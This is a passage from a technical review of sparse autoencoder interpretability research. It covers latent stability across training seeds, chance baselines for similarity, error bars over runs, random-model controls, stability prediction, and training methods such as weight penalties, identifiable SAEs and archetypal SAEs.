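Instability is a weak objection to using a single dictionary for claims about total reconstruction or average scores, because the latents that carry most of the reconstruction usually return and the others at least occupy the same region. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also reports a summary figure that was stable even though many individual latents were not. Only 55 percent of latents in its largest retrained dictionaries matched across seeds, but the share with counterparts in every larger dictionary was almost identical for the two seeds, at 48.5 and 48.8 percent.

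A claim about a named latent needs more than evidence that two dictionaries cover the same region. Dictionaries whose latents all match must cover the same region, but two dictionaries can do so without their latents matching. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two neural networks can agree under a weak criterion and disagree under a stronger one.

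Li's weighted combinations of latents in image models come closest to directly testing the reply that a second dictionary holds the same information along different axes. If it does, some weighted sum of its latents should have the same effect on the model as the original latent. In the three set-ups, such sums reproduced the effect of removing a latent in only 41, 47 and 62 more of the 2,560 cases than the single best match did. A shared region was not enough, probably because a fixed weighted sum of other latents often can't copy when the original latent activates.

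Li also counted the latents whose removal had the same effect as removing their match in all four other dictionaries, and found 50, 211 and 368 of 640 in the three set-ups. In the first set-up, 12 percent of individual comparisons succeeded. If every latent had the same chance of success, almost none would have succeeded in all four comparisons, but 8 percent did. The successes were concentrated in a group of dependable latents, much like the upper peak in GPT-2.

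The effect of removing a group of latents can vary less across dictionaries than the effect of removing a single member. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) repeated its removal experiments with four SAE seeds and measured how much the model's prediction of its own error changed. Removing one family of latents lowered the predicted error by 0.085 to 0.093 in every dictionary. Removing a single latent from that family lowered it by 0.059 in the original dictionary but by only 0.011 and 0.015 in two others, below the study's threshold for an effect. Removing another latent raised the predicted error every time, by 0.19 to 0.61. A confidence interval from one dictionary would not have included this variation.

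The claim that GPT-2 devotes part of its activation space to word beginnings could therefore survive retraining even if every latent involved changed, but the claim that GPT-2 has a feature for words that begin with "Tor" probably would not if the evidence is one unstable latent. Retraining a small dictionary to check this directly takes little compute. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* retrains its 15-latent SAE with five seeds, because the taxonomy it supports is meant to be interpreted category by category, and reports an average similarity of 0.89 between partner latents.

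### Building a dictionary from several runs

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines dictionaries by averaging the reconstructions of SAEs trained with different seeds. This reduces the variance of the reconstruction, but the combined dictionary contains every latent from every run, including near-copies.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead built a dictionary of the original size. They went through the latents of several SAEs in order and added each to a pool unless the pool already had one with a similarity of at least 0.7. They then estimated each pooled latent's probability of reappearing, kept the 16,384 with the highest probabilities, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. For comparison, they built other dictionaries from the latents least likely to reappear and from a random selection.

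The dictionary of probable latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The dictionary of the least probable latents did worse than a randomly initialized SAE with the same brief training. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to exclude most unstable latents.

| SAEBench metric | Ordinary TopK SAE | Most probable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
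| SCR, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Chanin's audit is useful for judging these differences, although it used other SAEs. The gain of 0.032 in the explanation score is several times the noise from rescoring, so it is probably real for these two dictionaries. The gain in sparse probing is less certain. The small losses on SCR and TPP mean little because both metrics are noisy and failed Chanin's validity tests.

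The extra training also made some of the selected latents less stable. In the example the paper shows, every selected latent had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before this training, and some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction and not just random artefacts. It also means that the training objective pulls a dictionary partly back towards directions that depend on the run.

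The experiment measures how often the pooled latents appear in ordinary dictionaries. It doesn't show whether two teams that each pooled their own runs would get the same dictionary. One could test this without any new full-length training by building one pooled dictionary from the first 48 existing SAEs and another from the last 48, then matching their latents. If far more of them returned than the 75 percent for ordinary dictionaries, pooling would make claims about named latents more reliable, but it would require training many SAEs to get one dictionary.

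## What similarity between two dictionaries is expected by chance

Two dictionaries of random directions have a PW-MCC above zero because the matching gives each latent the best available partner from thousands of candidates, and that partner will be slightly similar by chance. An average similarity of 0.16 could therefore mean that two training runs agree a little or not at all. Telling these apart requires a baseline, the score that random dictionaries of the same size would get.

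### The best of many random directions

The cosine similarity between a fixed direction and a random one, both of length 1 in d dimensions, averages zero because the random direction is as likely to point away from the fixed one as towards it. If the axes are rotated so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis, the similarity is the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the similarity is therefore 1/√d, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the same baseline for text embeddings and notes that over 99.7 percent of random pairs fall within three standard deviations, or ±0.108.

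A latent has F candidate partners. In many dimensions the similarity is close to normally distributed, so the chance that one candidate exceeds a value t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). The best of F candidates should be near the value that about one in F exceeds:

F × exp(−dt²/2) = 1

t = √(2 ln F / d)

For d = 768 and F = 16,384, this is √(2 × 9.70 / 768), or about 0.16.

The formula gives a slightly high value because exp(−dt²/2) overstates how often large similarities occur. If G(t) is the exact chance that one similarity is below t, the chance that all F are below t is G(t)^F, and the mean of the largest similarity under that distribution is about 0.14. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026 workshop) derived the baseline from order statistics of this kind, and its predictions were within 0.03 percent of the values measured on random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024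 dimensions.

The width of the dictionary has little effect on the result because F appears only inside a logarithm. Eight times as many latents would raise the result from 0.16 to 0.18. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) makes the related point that close matches among random vectors become noticeable only when the number of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

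### High cutoffs and low averages

Chance similarity does not matter at a cutoff of 0.7 in a language model's activation space. In 768 dimensions, 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, and the chance that any pair from two random dictionaries of 16,384 latents reaches it is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. Random directions would regularly pass the cutoff only in about two dozen dimensions or fewer. The 42 percent overlap on Pythia-160M therefore needs no correction for matches between random directions.

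A chance baseline is especially important for average similarities in few dimensions. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE's final recovery score of 0.63 was about what an untrained dictionary would get.

### Agreement keeps rising after reconstruction settles

Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), the SAEs reconstructed activations well and the loss had settled, but the similarity between seeds, averaged over each latent's nearest neighbour, was indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline.

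*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, also from an ICML 2026 workshop, found the same pattern in SAEs trained with little compute on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. With a baseline of 0.160, for example, similarity would be at most 0.162. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement in when latents activate and what they do lagged behind. The same abstract appears under a second title, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

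On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu varied the number of latents from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank. With enough training, every size reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline, and the apparent threshold beyond which wider dictionaries had looked unstable disappeared.

This result conflicts with the usual finding that wider dictionaries agree less. Similarity stayed at a nearly constant multiple of the random baseline, which rises by about a sixth or more across Liu's range of sizes, so raw similarity did not fall. Paulo and Belrose found that average similarity does fall with width on Pythia-160M when training is fixed at 8 billion tokens. Wider dictionaries may need longer to converge, in which case some of the decline in earlier studies reflects stopping training too soon. But Liu's dictionaries had at most about 10,000 latents, and nobody has shown that the same holds for 131,000.

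Multiples of the baseline are also hard to compare between models, because the baseline falls as the dimension grows. The table below also gives the share of the possible gain over chance, (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), where s is the similarity and s₀ is the baseline. The baselines for Song and colleagues are estimates that account for one-to-one matching and absolute values.

| SAEs | Dimensions | Average similarity | Expected by chance | Multiple of chance | Share of possible gain |
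|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, TopK on the arithmetic transformer | 128 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 61% |
| Song and colleagues, TopK on Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.82 | 0.15 | About 6 | 79% |
| Song and colleagues, TopK on Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.79 | 0.09 | About 9 | 77% |

Gemma has a lower similarity than Pythia but a much higher multiple of its chance baseline. Likewise, Liu's multiple of up to 4.7 on Pythia-410M is higher than 2.44, but the raw similarity there can't have been above about 0.57. The safest practice is to report both the similarity and the baseline, as *PhysSAE* (2026) does in a study of networks that solve physics equations.

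### Similarity that a random baseline doesn't catch

The formula assumes that random directions spread evenly over all dimensions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so latents that merely follow the data will crowd together. If the variance along the k-th main direction is λ_k, the effective number of dimensions for this purpose is

m = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

and m replaces d in the formula. This could matter for Paulo and Belrose's pairs whose encoder and decoder disagreed about the partner. Their average similarity of 0.33 is twice the usual baseline, but it would be pure chance if the latents effectively filled fewer than 200 of the 768 dimensions. A fairer baseline would draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which Korznikov and colleagues already do for some of their control SAEs. Randomly rotating one trained dictionary is another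 option, which keeps the angles between its own latents.

Shared starting weights are more misleading, because they can make two dictionaries similar even when the runs have learned nothing in common. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10 percent of training, many decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their starting directions. If two runs start from the same weights and drift in unrelated ways, their similarity at that stage would be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, several times the random baseline. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from mixtures of real data points, had looked unusually stable because of shared initialisation.

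Training tricks can have a similar effect. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, similarity jumped to a peak of 0.888 at epoch 10, nearly three times the baseline, then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Liu could tell that the agreement was temporary only by measuring it at several points in training.

Even a genuine match in direction can be a poor match in function. As a check, Li made copies of image-model SAEs that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder weights to different latents. Each latent's similarity to its match was exactly 1, yet none of the 640 pairs passed Li's removal test. For latents with similarity c, activations with a cosine of ρ across tokens, and activation sizes in the ratio r, the relative difference between their contributions to the layer is

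1 + r² − 2rcρ

With c = 1 and r = 1, a ρ of 0.8 already gives 0.4, above the 0.25 that Li allows.

The random baseline for Li's test is close to zero. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions (3,200 pairs in each set-up), and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. A pass rate of 12 percent, though low, is therefore well above what chance would produce, which may not be true of an average similarity of 0.12.

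### Nine runs, 36 pairs

Testing whether dictionaries are more similar than chance requires an error bar as well as a baseline. Nine dictionaries form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, but the 36 similarities are not independent. Each dictionary appears in eight pairs, so one unusual run lowers eight similarities together. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* therefore treats the pairs as dependent.

A simple model writes the similarity of runs i and j as μ + u_i + u_j + e_ij, where u_i is how typical run i is and e_ij belongs only to the pair. If the u terms have standard deviation s_u and the e terms s_e, the average over all pairs of S runs has variance

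4s_u²/S + 2s_e²/(S(S − 1))

The first term shrinks with the number of runs, not the number of pairs. If it dominates, dividing the standard deviation of the 36 similarities by √36 gives a standard error about a third of its correct value.

The jackknife avoids the problem by leaving out one dictionary at a time. For each run i, drop every pair that includes it and average the rest, which gives m_i. If m̄ is the mean of these averages, the standard error is

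√( (S − 1)/S × Σ (m_i − m̄)² )

Here is an invented example with four runs, the last of them unusual. Their six similarities are:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| B | | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| C | | | 0.73 |

The six pairs have an average similarity of 0.77. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.014. Leaving out runs A, B, C and D in turn gives averages of 0.763, 0.753, 0.763 and 0.800, and a jackknife standard error of 0.031, more than twice as large. With four runs, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is about 3.2, so the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.87. With nine runs, the multiplier is 2.3. Two runs give a single pair, which is too few to calculate an interval.

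The correction is sometimes too small to matter. Song and colleagues' repeated values for one recipe differed by at most 0.001, because each value averages over thousands of latents. Li computes intervals by resampling latents while holding the five trained SAEs fixed, which in principle leaves out variation between runs. But for layer 6 of DINOv2, between 55 and 76 of each SAE's 512 pairs passed, a spread no wider than sampling 128 latents per SAE would produce on its own. The jackknife is most useful when a paper claims a small difference between recipes, or when each run also uses a new sample of text.

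### SAEs with random parts

Explanation scores also need a baseline. Suppose a dictionary scores 0.90 with a standard error of 0.007, and an SAE with random parts scores 0.88. Scoring 100 times as many latents would cut the standard error to 0.0007, but most of the 0.90 still wouldn't be evidence that training found anything. A claim about learned features depends on the difference between the two scores, so the confidence interval should be for that difference.

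Korznikov and colleagues, in a paper first released in February 2026, built three controls. One fixes the decoder at random directions, one lets each direction move only as far as a similarity of 0.8 with its start, and one fixes the encoder's directions so that training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

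| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that the controls match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two architectures and three combinations of model and layer, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The paper reports that roughly a quarter of the probing and causal editing comparisons were not significant, but the actual share is 19 of 60, nearly a third. With three seeds per group, the test could have missed real differences in many of those 19.

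The control that scored 0.88 for interpretability is also far from random. Its directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of being that close to a given feature. But a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until their similarity is 0.6, and the one that starts closest among 73,728 latents could reach about 0.67, just short of the cutoff that stability studies use. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowered variance explained to 69 percent but left the causal editing score at 0.68, so that score doesn't depend much on the extra freedom to turn. The published test of stricter limits did not include explanation scores.

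Fixing the decoder is an odd control for an explanation score because the score doesn't use the decoder. A trained encoder can find a coherent pattern for a latent even if the latent's decoder direction is arbitrary. The fixed-encoder SAE is a better test. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, on a version of the score where guessing gets 0.5. Explanation scores therefore do detect randomness in the encoder, which is the part of the SAE they measure.

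### SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In another control, they replaced each token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) with new random noise every time the token appeared.

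On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues computed each score from 100 latents and ran five seeds only on the smallest model, so the measurements are least precise where the trained and randomised scores are most similar. If scores vary between latents as much as in Chanin's audit, this comparison could easily miss a true gap of 0.03 at a single layer, but not a large gap at every layer.

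One objection is that the scores may be right. A random transformer's activations still carry information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a latent for "trainers" or "papers", and a description of that latent will predict its activity well. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might be faithfully capturing this simple computation. The score measures how well a description fits a latent, so a high score isn't direct evidence that the model learned the concept. The control undermines only papers that infer such learning from the score.

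Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate the models. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and ln 8, about 2.1, for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and high scores. In the random models it stayed low, and the latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

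The overlap may be limited to language models of a certain size. In Anthropic's 2023 work, explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and a 2024 study of chess found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because its concepts are sparse before any model processes them, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. Each study needs to run its own random control, because a control from one kind of data or model can't replace a control from another.

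## Predicting stability from one run, and training for it

To find out whether a latent returns, a team usually has to train more dictionaries, which many teams lack the resources to do. Some researchers therefore try to use the one dictionary a team already has to predict which latents would return. Others change the training so that more latents return. Prediction works well enough to rank the latents in a dictionary by how likely they are to return, but not to determine how many would.

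### Six statistics from one dictionary

For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. They call a latent stable if it has a match in both other seeds and unstable if it has a match in neither. They then calculated six statistics for each latent from a single run:

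- activation frequency
- mean activation on the tokens where the latent is active
- neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary
- reconstruction contribution, the rise in squared error when the latent is set to zero on those tokens
- the length of its encoder weights
- its encoder bias, which acts as an activation threshold

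Lim and colleagues used a logistic regression to combine the statistics into one number per latent. They fitted it on four fifths of the latents and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until every latent had been tested. They report the AUROC (the AUC from the first section), which here is the probability that the regression ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one.

| Statistic | AUROC on its own | AUROC of the other five |
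|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Encoder length | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |
| All six | 0.869 | – |

Song and colleagues found that frequently activating latents are more consistent, but frequency is a weak predictor here and adds nothing once the other five statistics are known.

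About 76 percent of the labelled latents are stable. If the classifier's output is normally distributed in each group, the values above imply that keeping the half it rates most stable would raise this to roughly 95 percent. Choosing half by frequency alone would raise it to about 82 percent.

### Why crowded latents return

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They had reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom in where to place the latents. One explanation they offer for the result is that crowded regions represent important concepts, which need many latents in every run.

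The link between crowding and stability could be merely a by-product of geometry, since both come from decoder directions. To test this, Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which destroys any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached a similarity of 0.7, so they labeled the best-matching latents "stable", in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

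The rotation can't rule out every geometric explanation. Both dictionaries are trained on the same activations, so their latents probably crowd into the same regions. A latent in a crowded region could pass the cutoff by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Rotating one dictionary moves its crowded regions elsewhere, so crowding would stop predicting stability even if this explanation were correct.

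Activations provide a better test. Stable latents and their matches respond to much the same tokens (median correlation 0.90). The correlation was higher for the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87), the opposite of what we would expect if neighbours were causing false matches. Lim and colleagues also tried a stricter label that required a correlation of at least 0.5 with both matches, and the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.872.

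### Larger models and GPT-2

Fitting the classifier requires labels from several seeds, but a team could use a classifier that somebody else has already fitted. The table shows how well the Pythia-70M classifier works on other models. Each statistic must be standardized, using a mean and standard deviation from either Pythia-70M or the other model.

| Tested on | Scaled with Pythia-70M's values | Scaled with the new model's values | Classifier fitted on the new model | Frequency alone |
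|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

On GPT-2, the classifier did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much on GPT-2 as on Pythia-70M, so before rescaling it outweighed the other five statistics. Rescaling doesn't require any new training runs.

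Activation frequency did not help Lim and colleagues predict stability on GPT-2, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents activate more than twice as often as unstable ones on that model. The two results may be compatible. Lim and colleagues excluded the rarest latents, those that activated fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. A few very frequent latents can also raise an average without changing the typical ranking.

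### A ranking without a level

The published AUROC is probably higher than a team would get for a whole dictionary, because it was calculated without the latents that matched in only one of the two other seeds. On Pythia-160M, these make up about 16 percent of the latents that activated often enough to be tested.

When Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds, the AUROC for crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857. The result therefore doesn't depend on having only three seeds, but some of the rise could come from dropping more of the hard cases. A latent with a 0.75 chance of matching in each seed would go unlabelled 38 percent of the time with three seeds and 68 percent of the time with five. A fairer test could use Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 dictionaries to check how well the six statistics, calculated for the anchor dictionary, predict the reappearance probability of every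 latent, including those with intermediate probabilities.

A bigger problem is that AUROC depends only on the order of the latents. Lim and colleagues also gave the stable and unstable groups equal total weight when fitting the classifier, so its output isn't the probability that a latent will return. The results for different values of k show why this matters:

| Active latents per token (k) | Latents active often enough to test | Stable latents | AUROC, all six statistics |
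|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.868 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.863 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.708 |

A team with only the k = 256 dictionary could still rank its latents, but the ranking wouldn't show that almost none of them are stable. The 69 percent of latents that never activated are an obvious warning sign here, but they don't fully explain the drop, because only about 16 percent of the latents that activated often enough were stable. The activations have just 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents is barely sparse, and many different dictionaries may reconstruct the data equally well.

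A classifier can also predict stability less well once the SAEs have been trained for longer. One fitted after 50 million tokens had an AUROC of 0.937 then, but at most 0.697 on the same SAEs after a billion tokens. Over the same period, the stable share of labelled latents rose from 15 to 76 percent.

All the runs also used the same text in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether the same latents reappear when the order changes. None of their language models has more than 410 million parameters.

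When a second training run is feasible, it gives much better evidence of stability than a prediction does. Prediction is most useful for public SAEs that nobody is likely to retrain, if somebody has fitted a classifier on similar ones.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung use a simpler signal, the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions, which they call the alignment score. It correlated at 0.65 with the latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a second dictionary, but at only 0.32 with the explanation score. They then train SAEs in which this product is exactly 1 for every latent, which adds no settings to tune. On Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries from different seeds became more similar. The method also removes nearly all dead latents, which would raise the average similarity even if the other latents were no more stable.

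### A weight penalty that explanation scores miss

Early attempts to train for reproducibility compared dictionaries during training. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Marks and colleagues train two SAEs in parallel and push them towards the same latents. This doubles the training compute, and because the two SAEs were trained to agree, their agreement is weak evidence that a third would find the same latents.

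Jedryszek and Crook's method, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, needs only one SAE. They add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss of a TopK SAE:

ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_w (‖W_E‖² + ‖W_D‖²)

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Every decoder direction has a fixed length of 1, so the decoder term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. Latents that contribute little to reconstruction shrink towards zero and stop activating.

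Jedryszek and Crook tested this on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds. The shared latents in the table are those that pass Paulo and Belrose's double test. The last three rows are for k = 40.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents shared across seeds | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Average similarity to the nearest latent | At most 0.32 | About 0.7 |
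| Live latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled latents with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The mean explanation score barely changed, although the shared fraction rose more than tenfold and steering success roughly doubled. A team that compared only the mean score would have concluded that the penalty made no difference. The penalised SAE also had a drawback that the mean didn't reflect. Of its sampled latents, 38 percent had no valid explanation, and the mean excludes these.

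The shared fraction rose mostly because there were fewer latents in total. Two percent of 16,384 is about 330 latents, and 35 percent of 1,699 is about 600. The number of shared latents therefore seems to have at least nearly doubled, which is a real gain but much smaller than the rise from 2 to 35 percent.

Training a smaller dictionary might work just as well, since smaller ones usually share a larger fraction of their latents across seeds, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable size, but they didn't train an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents to check.

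Their SAEs were also unusually unstable without the penalty. Fewer than 10 percent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found that 64 percent were stable on the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Short training could explain it, since few latents in Lim and colleagues' runs were stable after 50 million tokens. The penalty might therefore help much less with SAEs trained for longer.

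The steering result needs similar care. Jedryszek and Crook added each latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote text, using three prompts per latent, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text moved towards the described concept. They could test only latents that had a description. If the 115 latents without one had failed every time, the success rate with the penalty would have been 72 out of 900, or 8.0 percent. The difference from 6.3 percent would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The comparison also uses only one dictionary per condition, so it doesn't measure how much the doubling would vary with retraining, even though the paper is about differences between seeds.

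The penalty's apparent benefit can depend on the measure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from 1.7 to 22.5 percent. But the average similarity over all latents fell from 0.48 to 0.39, probably because this average includes latents that the penalty killed.

### Identifiable SAEs

Two dictionaries can have identical directions and still describe the same text with different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this by constructing a dictionary in which two different pairs of latents span the same plane. An encoder can use either pair and reconstruct the activations equally well. The paper therefore measures whether dictionaries agree on which latents activate, as well as on the directions.

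Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes a TopK SAE in two ways. The first change is to keep the k activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so that one latent can do the work of two opposite ones. This change alone is called AbsTopK. The other is a penalty on similar directions among latents that are likely to be active together. For a set S of such latents, the penalty is

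R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i≠j} cos²(d_i, d_j)

which is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. If two latents point almost the same way, the encoder can swap one for the other with little effect on the reconstruction, and the penalty discourages this. A further variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoder step with five steps that refine the activations.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The overlap column gives the Jaccard index, after matching, of the latents that two runs activate on the same token.

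| SAE | Similarity between seeds | Overlap in active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.398 means two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. If someone explains a model's response to one sentence by listing the active latents, much of that list will probably change after retraining, even with a directional similarity above 0.8.

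On Pythia, all of the improvement came from allowing negative activations, and the penalty reversed some of it. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding that crowded latents reappear more often, since the penalty pushes some latents apart. On the image model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The iSAE paper's abstract claims lower reconstruction error and improved stability, but no variant achieves both on real activations. The iSAE is more stable than TopK but has about 8 percent more error, while iSAE-ME has less error but is less stable.

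Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must agree closely if their reconstruction error is small enough and their co-active directions are distinct enough. They later checked the proof in Lean, found one assumption too weak, and replaced it. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, and none of the SAEs in the table has an error near zero.

An independent comparison supports the basic result. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE with three seeds that changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. On the image model CLIP, with 12,288 latents, similarity between seeds was 0.558 for TopK and 0.683 for the iSAE. But with the iSAE, the score of a probe that could use only one latent to recognise a class of images fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

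The paper's own method, ConSDL, reached 0.780. It finds the best activations for each token by solving a small optimisation problem instead of using an encoder, which makes training about ten times slower than TopK at this dictionary size. As with the weight penalty, an ordinary benchmark could miss the gain in reproducibility. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.73 on single-latent probing and TopK scored 0.72.

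Choi and colleagues also showed that dictionaries can agree closely between seeds without being useful. A stripped-down version of ConSDL had a between-seed similarity of 0.84 on CLIP, but about 9,300 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. The full version had almost none. Papers that report similarity between seeds should also report duplicates.

### Archetypal SAEs and a shared starting point

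Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie each latent's direction to the data. They first group the activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm and take the centre c_j of each cluster. Each direction is then a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j + r_i

The weights w_ij can't be negative and must add to 1, and the length of r_i can't exceed a set limit, so each direction must stay close to real activations. On DINOv2, similarity between runs rose from 0.542 for TopK to 0.927, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 percent.

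The runs behind this result, which looks by far the best of any method here, started from identical dictionaries. Each latent begins at a cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) separated the effect of this shared start from that of the constraint. The table converts the paper's distances into similarities.

| SAE | DINOv2: similarity | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: similarity | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
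|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 57% | 0.800 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 54% | 0.830 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 57% | 0.888 | 91% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed activations better. When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from random starts, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average similarity to the nearest latent had reached about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for TopK.

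They also found that cosine similarity can be misleading for directions built from cluster centres. If the average activation is far from zero, all the centres point partly towards it. Subtracting the average reduced the mean similarity between pairs of centres from 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia to close to zero. Fel and colleagues describe standardising their data, which would solve this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

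The rebuttal is narrow. Its DINOv2 experiment uses only pictures of rabbits, its language experiments cover one layer of one model, and it uses the original paper's default settings. Choi and colleagues tried to include archetypal SAEs in their larger comparison but couldn't get them to train reliably enough.

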